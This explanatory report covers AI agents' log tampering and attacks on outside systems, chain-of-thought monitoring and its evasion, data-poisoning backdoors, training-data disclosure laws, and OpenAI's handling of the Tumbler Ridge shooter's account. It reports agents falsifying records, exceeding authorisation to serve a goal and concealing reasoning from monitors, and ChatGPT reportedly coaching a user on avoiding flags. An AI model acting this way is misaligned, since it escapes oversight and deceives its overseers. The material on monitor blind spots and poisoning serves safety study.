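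The two organisations also describe the agents' tampering with records differently. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agent had falsified some entries, making it look as if it had run a different command. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two organisations may be describing different records, but whether agents can alter the logs that reach a monitor matters, because a monitor is of little use if they can.

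It is safer to keep some records where the agent cannot reach them. The alerts that brought in OpenAI's responders in June and July came from security and system monitoring. On 19 July, for example, a security tool detected unusual requests involving login identities. Such a tool may not reveal an agent's purpose, but it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its own work.

These failures happened inside OpenAI, where the models had fewer safeguards than in its products for customers. In early experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the standard instructions and software from those products. The company nevertheless extended monitoring for unwanted behaviour to all customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. More broadly, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause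 investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would also require a count of how often people use such agents.

### How far to trust a chain of thought

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote down what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but that it served the goal. Such notes give a monitor very clear evidence, but researchers from many organisations had already warned against depending on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring models' written reasoning promising but imperfect, and said that developers' choices could make it less useful.

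One concern is that a model might learn to control what its reasoning reveals. Researchers test this by, for example, telling a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported the reassuring result that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

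By September, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The rise across the three models is steep, but the figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they are not comparable with the March result. When OpenAI told Astra that it was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text.

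A model that can hide its reasoning may not do so in ordinary use. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of hidden messages within innocent-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious unwanted behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Better behaviour could explain the difference, but Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. If the flags depended on that text, some of the difference could come from poorer detection.

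A monitor can miss more violations when it has more text to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for the actions, or two models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to read the full reasoning, so the institute could not try another company's model as the monitor. The number of records in the simulation is unknown. In other researchers' tests, however, a chain of thought helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

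Even a model that is not deceptive may leave out what influenced its answer. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, researchers added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

An admission of wrongdoing in a model's chain of thought is good evidence, but the absence of one proves little. Some of OpenAI's newer monitoring layers reduce its dependence on chains of thought. According to Business Today, probes first examine the model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before the system brings in a person.

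Chains of thought also give some idea of how often models suspect that they are being tested. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for written suspicions of being tested. Depending on the model, such suspicions appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions it examined in Codex, its programming tool.

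Developers have some influence over how much a chain of thought reveals. Inc. Russia reported in November on an OpenAI study of why written reasoning had become less transparent between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The causes included the models' design, training and efforts to save computing power, as well as the models' greater ability. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

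## Checking training data and training runs

Some faults in a model's answers come from the text it was trained on. Developers look for these faults before release, but most models keep changing afterwards. Developers retrain them, businesses adapt them to particular jobs, and users' conversations may be used to train the next version. Each change can add training text that the earlier checks did not cover.

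### What people can check, and when

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The first checks cover where the text came from and what its owners allow. The licence for a newspaper's archive is easy to look up, but the permissions for a web page are harder to check because the page may name no owner and may contain somebody else's work.

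Software then filters the collection, for example by removing duplicates, abuse material and phone numbers. Staff can read samples of what the filter kept and what it removed to estimate how often it was wrong in each case. Personal data are especially hard to filter. A program easily recognises a card number, but a forum post about a neighbour's illness has no fixed pattern.

Later the insurer might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as 20,000 of its old letters to customers. Staff could read much of a set that size, and they should, because the letters describe injuries and debts, and a letter that quotes an outdated rule may teach the assistant a wrong answer. When the insurer adds this year's letters, staff can concentrate on those if the insurer kept a list of the old files. The list can include a short code computed from each file,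 which changes if anyone alters the file. These codes help establish which letters the insurer used, but they don't show whether the letters were suitable for training.

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require companies to disclose information about their training data and to renew the disclosure at certain points. Neither disclosure rule requires continuous monitoring, which would mean checking the data again as they change and acting on the findings.

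### The EU and California rules

The AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. Companies have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers all training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model looks up while answering.

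California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 items that developers must post on their websites. The table compares the main items with the EU's.

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type, such as text or video | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
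| Licensed and private datasets | Whether the company has licences from rightsholders; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Web pages the company collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect pages), dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | No separate item, though sources and dates of collection are required |
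| Personal information | No separate yes-or-no question | Whether the datasets include any |
| Users' data | Whether the company trained on exchanges with its models or data from its other services | No separate item |
| Text or images from other AI models | Which models produced them | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Copyright and cleaning | How the company respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Whether the data include protected works, and how and why the developer cleaned them |
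| Updates | Every six months if further training changes the contents, or sooner if the change is significant | Before each new release or substantial modification |

The EU's size ranges are very broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a model that learned from 260 billion tokens and one that learned from 9 trillion would fall in the same range. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type. Small companies may list fewer web domains, either the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is lower.

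Companies don't have to name individual works or reveal the exact mixture of their data, which the Commission treats as a trade secret. If the driver once described her accident on a motoring forum, she might find the forum's domain in a summary, but she couldn't tell from it whether her post was in the data. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they collected material from an unlisted domain.

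The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check that a company has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data, so it could accept a summary that leaves something out.

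California's duty applies to systems released since January 2022, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. It also covers companies that retrain or fine-tune a system for the public in a way that materially changes how it works. The law could therefore cover the insurer if it offered its adapted assistant to Californians. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists the exemptions, including systems solely for flying aircraft and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

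California's law requires a "high-level summary" of training data but doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI and Anthropic interpreted it in their own favor. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that their first filings gave general descriptions and left out details of particular datasets.

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court. An encyclopedia article, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, summarises the company's claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague, because it does not define terms such as "datasets", and that it endangers trade secrets. California's Department of Justice said it would defend the law. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think that the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic weaken the trade-secret claim, because both companies complied without revealing anything sensitive.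 This argument holds only if such general filings do comply, which the law's wording leaves open.

### Who has published a summary

For most of the EU duty's first year, the largest developers published no summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

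The later counts fit that explanation. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That list is preliminary, and some of those models may already be covered, because one summary can cover several models if the contents are identical.

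The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Small and publicly backed projects do best. Apertus, a Swiss model, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. xAI has published summaries for two models despite its lawsuit in California. Grok 4.5 has a C on both measures.

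A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues score up to 242 points of detail and treat optional fields as compulsory, so that companies get higher grades for volunteering more information. A high grade also gives little information about the data themselves. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed material, scored 100% on most sections partly because the template requires companies to disclose so little about licences.

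In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no company had listed the websites it collected from in its training data summary, although the template requires it. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used, so a publisher could not tell whether its pages were included. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had collected Reddit users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summaries gave no domains, so nobody could use them to check the claim. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, without saying whether it did.

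The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the office had asked about 20 companies about copyright and training data, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. According to Mondaq, these companies had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Such a request comes before any formal investigation and is not a finding that a company broke the law.

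### Planted documents

Even a complete summary of the training data would not reveal planted text. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

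They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

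The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A business therefore can't rely on a large fine-tuning set to dilute a few bad examples.

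The results have limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. More training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers carry out before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They have shown that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor, but not that anyone could get one into a finished product.

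The result is bad news for inspectors who read a random sample. If *k* of the *N* documents in a collection are planted, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is roughly:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, the training data contained about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was planted. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one planted document. She would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance, which would take about 15 years of full-time work at a minute each. She would also have to recognise the planted text, which might not stand out unless it was gibberish.

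Software can scan the whole collection instead, but rare targets cause the same problem as in classifiers for exchanges. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 155 million documents would produce 155,000 false flags and at most 250 true ones. Inspectors would probably do better to concentrate on sources that strangers can edit, and to record where each document came from. If someone found a backdoor after release, the developer could use those records to trace the documents responsible and search for others from the same source. Monitoring the model's answers might also reveal a backdoor, but only after somebody had used the trigger.

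### When chats become training data

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on chats from its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) if users allowed it. Until then it had generally left those chats out. Existing users had until 28 September to choose, which Anthropic later extended to 8 October. The window that asked for their permission had it switched on by default. The choice applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. If users agree, Anthropic also stores these chats for five years, as described earlier. The change did not affect businesses, government bodies or customers of the API.

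OpenAI's and Google's consumer rules in 2025 were broadly similar. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" or opened a temporary chat. Google used Gemini chats to improve its services unless the user turned off activity saving or used a temporary chat. None of the three companies trained by default on data from its paid business services.

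Opting out of training doesn't exclude every chat. A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also submit the related conversation. Under its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic could also use chats flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user had opted out. A chat flagged by mistake can therefore be used for training against the user's stated wish.

The EU template requires companies to disclose, with a yes or a no, whether they trained on users' exchanges, but not how many users were involved. For more detail, the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers people to each company's privacy statement.

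Logs kept for safety and logs kept for training intrude on people in different ways. A safety log has to stay linked to an account, but the company can delete it when the retention period ends. For training, the company doesn't need to know who wrote the text, and perhaps nobody will ever read it. But the text helps set the model's parameters, and deleting the original chat afterwards does not remove that influence. In rare cases, a model may reproduce text from its training data.

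A person could reasonably accept monitoring of their chats but refuse training on them, or the reverse. Someone who writes about her divorce may not mind a classifier checking the chat for threats, yet object to its use in building a product. Someone else may be glad to help improve the model but not want a stranger to read his messages. Companies that offer a single choice about "data" can't record either preference properly. Training on chats also gives strangers a way to put text into a model's training data, so developers need to screen chats for planted material as they would web pages.

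### Following a training run from the outside

An outsider who cannot see the data can still learn something from the machines. The arithmetic needed for training follows a rough rule:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained would have taken about 2 × 10²² operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 500 times as many.

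Data-centre records provide another way to estimate how much computation a training run used. If 10,000 chips run for 100 days and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold. These records show how large a run was, but not what the model learned.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to connect the two in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper about how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, a short code from which nobody could recover the parameters. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and require the developer to produce a matching record.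 They could then repeat short stretches of training to check that the recorded data led from one saved copy to the next. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, or a developer could train on machines the inspectors didn't know about.

Sampling works far better here than for planted documents, because a large run occupies many chips. Suppose an undeclared run uses a tenth of the chips in a data centre. If every chip keeps a usable fingerprint, a random sample of 44 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one used in the run, by the same formula as before. A sample of 44 documents from the poisoned collection has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of including a planted one.

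However, the scheme would miss small runs, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little computing. A matching record would also prove only that the developer trained on the stated data. The record would still match if those data contained 250 planted documents.

Researchers and companies have since built some of the parts. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests for whether a stated dataset produced a given model. One test relies on a model briefly doing better on text it has just seen. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced mathematical proofs that a training step was correct, without revealing the data. But each step took about 15 minutes to prove for a network with 10 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the largest model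 in the poisoning study. In late 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced optional software that can help data-centre operators locate their chips. These tools could support inspections, but they don't amount to the system that Shavit described.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. AI developers have mostly made these arguments about releasing models, but the model that reached the internet from OpenAI's systems that month was still in training.

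A useful safety case for a training run would need to explain what the model could access while it learned, which monitors covered the run, and who would stop it after an alert. It should also cover where the data came from, since the data could introduce a backdoor. The developer would be arguing for its own project, so the value of the case would depend on whether someone else could check it. At OpenAI in June, the alerts worked but staff let the test continue, and a reviewer who saw only a finished safety case would have had trouble spotting that gap.

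## From a flag to human review, a ban or the police

Flags on customers lead to harder decisions than the one OpenAI staff made about software in June 2026, when they let a test continue. A mistake can get an innocent person banned or visited by the police, but if the company does nothing, somebody may be killed.

### What happens after a flag

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot about a school shooting for a thriller, and a classifier flags his conversations for violence. Because attacks are rare, nearly all such flags involve harmless people. The company therefore starts with triage, sorting the flags by how serious and urgent they look. Software can do much of this, for example by using the priority ratings that Claude gives its own conversations. The company can leave minor breaches to automatic rules and have a person review conversations about killing.

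The human reviewer works for the company, not for the police or a court. OpenAI's reviewers can involve the police if they believe there is immediate danger, according to Financial Express. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that by February 2026 mental-health and behavioural professionals were also helping OpenAI with difficult cases.

A reviewer can read the flagged conversation and any earlier ones the company has kept. She may also have an email address, payment details and a rough location. She won't normally know whether the novelist has published anything, whether he owns a gun, or whether his family is worried about him. The police could find out some of this, but they don't have the conversations.

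The reviewer can dismiss a flag she thinks is a mistake. Otherwise the company can warn the user, limit what he can do or close his account. Business customers may get a letter first, as they do from AWS. A ban needs less evidence than a referral to the police, because the company only has to find that the user broke its rules. It can reasonably ban someone for violent content even if it doubts he will hurt anybody.

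A ban does little to stop a determined person, who can open another account. It can also make them harder to watch, because the new account starts without the old one's history unless the company connects the two.

OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal. The novelist could explain his book, and he would have a better chance if he knew which messages had caused the ban. But a company that gives detailed reasons also teaches real offenders what to avoid. An appeal doesn't help a user who never hears that he was referred to the police, and OpenAI can't take back what it has told them even if it restores his account after a mistaken ban.

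Anthropic has published totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. Such totals can mix spammers and resellers with people who threaten violence. OpenAI has published counts of government requests for user data and of its reports of child sexual abuse material. Neither count covers cases in which the company contacts the police unprompted because it fears an attack. The public would need the number of such cases, and some idea of how often the police found a real danger, to judge whether a company refers too many people or too few.

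### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's handling of one account has made these decisions a political issue in Canada. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations.

About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Financial Express. Some thought the messages pointed to a possible real attack and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others questioned whether the messages met the standard for doing so. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company banned the account.

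OpenAI's threshold at the time was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company says it has to weigh possible violence against users' privacy and the distress a police visit can cause when the evidence is weak.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the attack.

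Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI's decision in June may have been correct if judged only by whether an attack was "imminent". This is a weakness of the threshold, which suits a person who says he is on his way to a school with a gun but can miss someone whose interest in killing develops over months.

Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times because of concerns about her mental health, and at one point firearms were temporarily removed. OpenAI probably didn't know about this history, and the police didn't have her messages. Together, the history and the messages would have made a stronger case for concern than either did alone, though nobody can know what officers would have done with both.

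### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. According to BetaKit, the company disclosed the second account in the letter and promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also described new criteria for referrals, which it had been refining with outside experts for several months.

The new criteria still require an "imminent and credible risk". The main change is that OpenAI is now more willing to find such a risk even when a user does not mention a target, a weapon or a time, which in practice lowers the threshold. OpenAI said it would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it discovered the account today.

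It is hard to know how reassuring that is, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many it would refer to the police. Few people would object to 20 referrals, but the police would have great trouble following up 20,000. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been asked to review previously flagged cases, which could supply such a count.

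Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments. He said Canadians deserved more clarity about how people review these cases and how companies apply their thresholds. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published the first public description of what both of Van Rootselaar's accounts contained, by Mark Follman, a reporter who had read large parts of the chat history. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman found that ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but also reportedly explained why her first account had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid another flag. Follman asked OpenAI whether its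 systems ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer.

If they did not, a lower referral threshold would have made no difference to that account, because reviewers can only refer users whom the monitoring flags. If they did, OpenAI had a later and perhaps better chance to act than the one in June.

### What the lawsuits claim

Victims, their families and witnesses have sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Thirty new suits followed in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said they came after the company walked away from mediation, which he called disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

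The province said in July that it would also sue, and on 21 September it announced that it had filed a case accusing OpenAI of negligence for failing to alert the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province sued in California because OpenAI had made its decision there. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested the allegations. The table sets the main claims beside OpenAI's position.

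| Question | What plaintiffs allege or journalists report | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers want to call the police? | The province says the review team recommended it and leaders refused. Plaintiffs say two employees found a credible threat | The case did not meet its threshold |
| Did the messages point to this attack? | *Mother Jones* reports discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping mall, and questions about school shootings on the day itself | None of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school |
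| Would a referral have prevented the attack? | The province says one telephone call to the RCMP could have done so | The case involves local policing, mental-health care and gun regulation, so a court in British Columbia should hear it |
| Did OpenAI have a legal duty to tell the police? | Yes, and it was negligent not to | No |

Accounts of the review differ on whether the team agreed. "The review team recommended a referral" suggests that leaders overruled a consensus, while the *Wall Street Journal* describes a divided group. Internal records could show which account is more accurate.

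Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The decline may help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not drive her to violence, but it is irrelevant to whether the company should have called the police in June. The province and the school district count more than 29,000 messages, nearly three times OpenAI's figure. One side may be including ChatGPT's replies, or the two may be counting different accounts.

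In September OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss dozens of claims so that courts in British Columbia could hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, the most important evidence, are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss 41 suits outright, arguing that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech and that the company had no duty to tell the police.

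The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not ruled on either request. She scheduled a hearing on the choice of country for 17 December. On 3 December she rejected most of OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, with instructions for making weapons removed. The order does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation as reasons for secrecy. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the RCMP took no position before the court.

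British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, focusing on how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. OpenAI did not supply the information the office first requested and is now challenging a September order to produce it, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

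### How likely must an attack be?

Words such as "credible" and "imminent" do not specify how much risk a company should accept before it calls the police. A simple calculation makes the choice clearer.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will attack someone. If he would have attacked, referring him brings a benefit *B*. If he would not, referring him has a cost *C*, which includes a frightening visit, a possible police record and the officers' wasted time. The average gain from a referral is:

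*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

The gain is positive, and the company should refer him, when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a justified referral does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, then *B* = 99*C* and the threshold is 1%. A company that referred users who each had a 1% chance of attacking would, on average, report 99 harmless people for each dangerous one, and the good and harm would balance.

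| Benefit of a justified referral, compared with the cost of a needless one | Refer if the probability exceeds | Needless referrals for each justified one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 9 |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 99 |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 999 |

*B* is the benefit of the referral, so it depends on how likely the police are to prevent a shooting as well as on how many people the shooting could kill. If they would stop only one in ten of the attackers referred to them, *B* falls from 99*C* to 9.9*C*, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. The police visits to Van Rootselaar's home are relevant to *B* because they show that officers could act, since firearms left the house for a time, but also that earlier police involvement did not prevent the shooting.

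Nobody has good data for *p*, so the calculation can't give a precise answer. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who write violent fantasies to a chatbot later attacks someone. To raise the estimate for one of them to 1%, a reviewer would need evidence about 1,000 times as common among attackers as among the rest. A detailed plan with a date and a purchased weapon might be that strong, but violent stories are not, since plenty of novelists and gamers write them. Reviewers who pick the most alarming cases from thousands will also tend to overestimate the danger, because they will have misread some of those cases as worse than they are. They could correct their estimates only if the police told them what happened after earlier referrals.

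The harm *C* from a mistake also varies from person to person. A visit from armed officers is more dangerous for someone whose community the police treat harshly, or for someone who may not understand the officers' commands. If everyone has the same threshold, these people bear more of the harm from mistakes. The company can't easily correct for this, because it would have to guess users' race or disability and apply different standards based on the guess.

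The formula is also limited because it compares calling the police only with doing nothing. Someone in crisis who writes that he wants to die and take others with him may need a counsellor more urgently than an officer, and a police visit could make things worse. The company could put him in touch with a crisis service, have a specialist read more of the conversation, or watch the account for longer. These steps have fewer drawbacks than a referral, so they make sense even when an attack is less likely. They are less suitable when an attack may be hours away.

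Finally, referrals affect people who are never referred. If users learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop describing violent thoughts. They lose whatever help the chatbot might have given, and the company loses the warning. Some may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, which no company monitors. If each referral causes an additional cost *D* of this kind, the threshold becomes:

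*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* = 99*C*, a *D* four times as large as *C* raises the threshold from 1% to 5%. Nobody has measured *D* for chatbots. It probably depends on publicity, since one widely reported mistake could deter more people than a hundred referrals that the public never hears about.

The formula is therefore more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them. Two people who agree that eight deaths are terrible may still choose very different thresholds if one expects the police to prevent attacks and the other expects them to frighten teenagers.

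### The comparison with therapists

Some professionals already have a duty to act on threats they hear in confidence. The best-known case began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1969, when a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

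In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

In October 2026 Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims, relied on this duty in his case against OpenAI. The company answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI does not think the same standard should apply to it. OpenAI made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known what the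 gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

The licence may decide the legal question, but it does not settle the moral one. The therapist has a duty because he has learned of a danger that the victim cannot see, and a company whose staff have read a flagged chat may be in the same position. Users also tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a therapist.

The stronger objection is that a therapist is better able to judge the risk. Therapists know their patients, can ask what they meant and are trained to assess risk. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion about a person during the conversation, while an AI system is simply having the conversation. He thinks companies would need a separate system to detect dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's classifiers and reviewers are such a system, but the reviewers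 read the messages afterwards and cannot see the person's face.

Under the same reporting rule, a therapist may report one patient in a career, while a company with hundreds of millions of users could report thousands of people a year.

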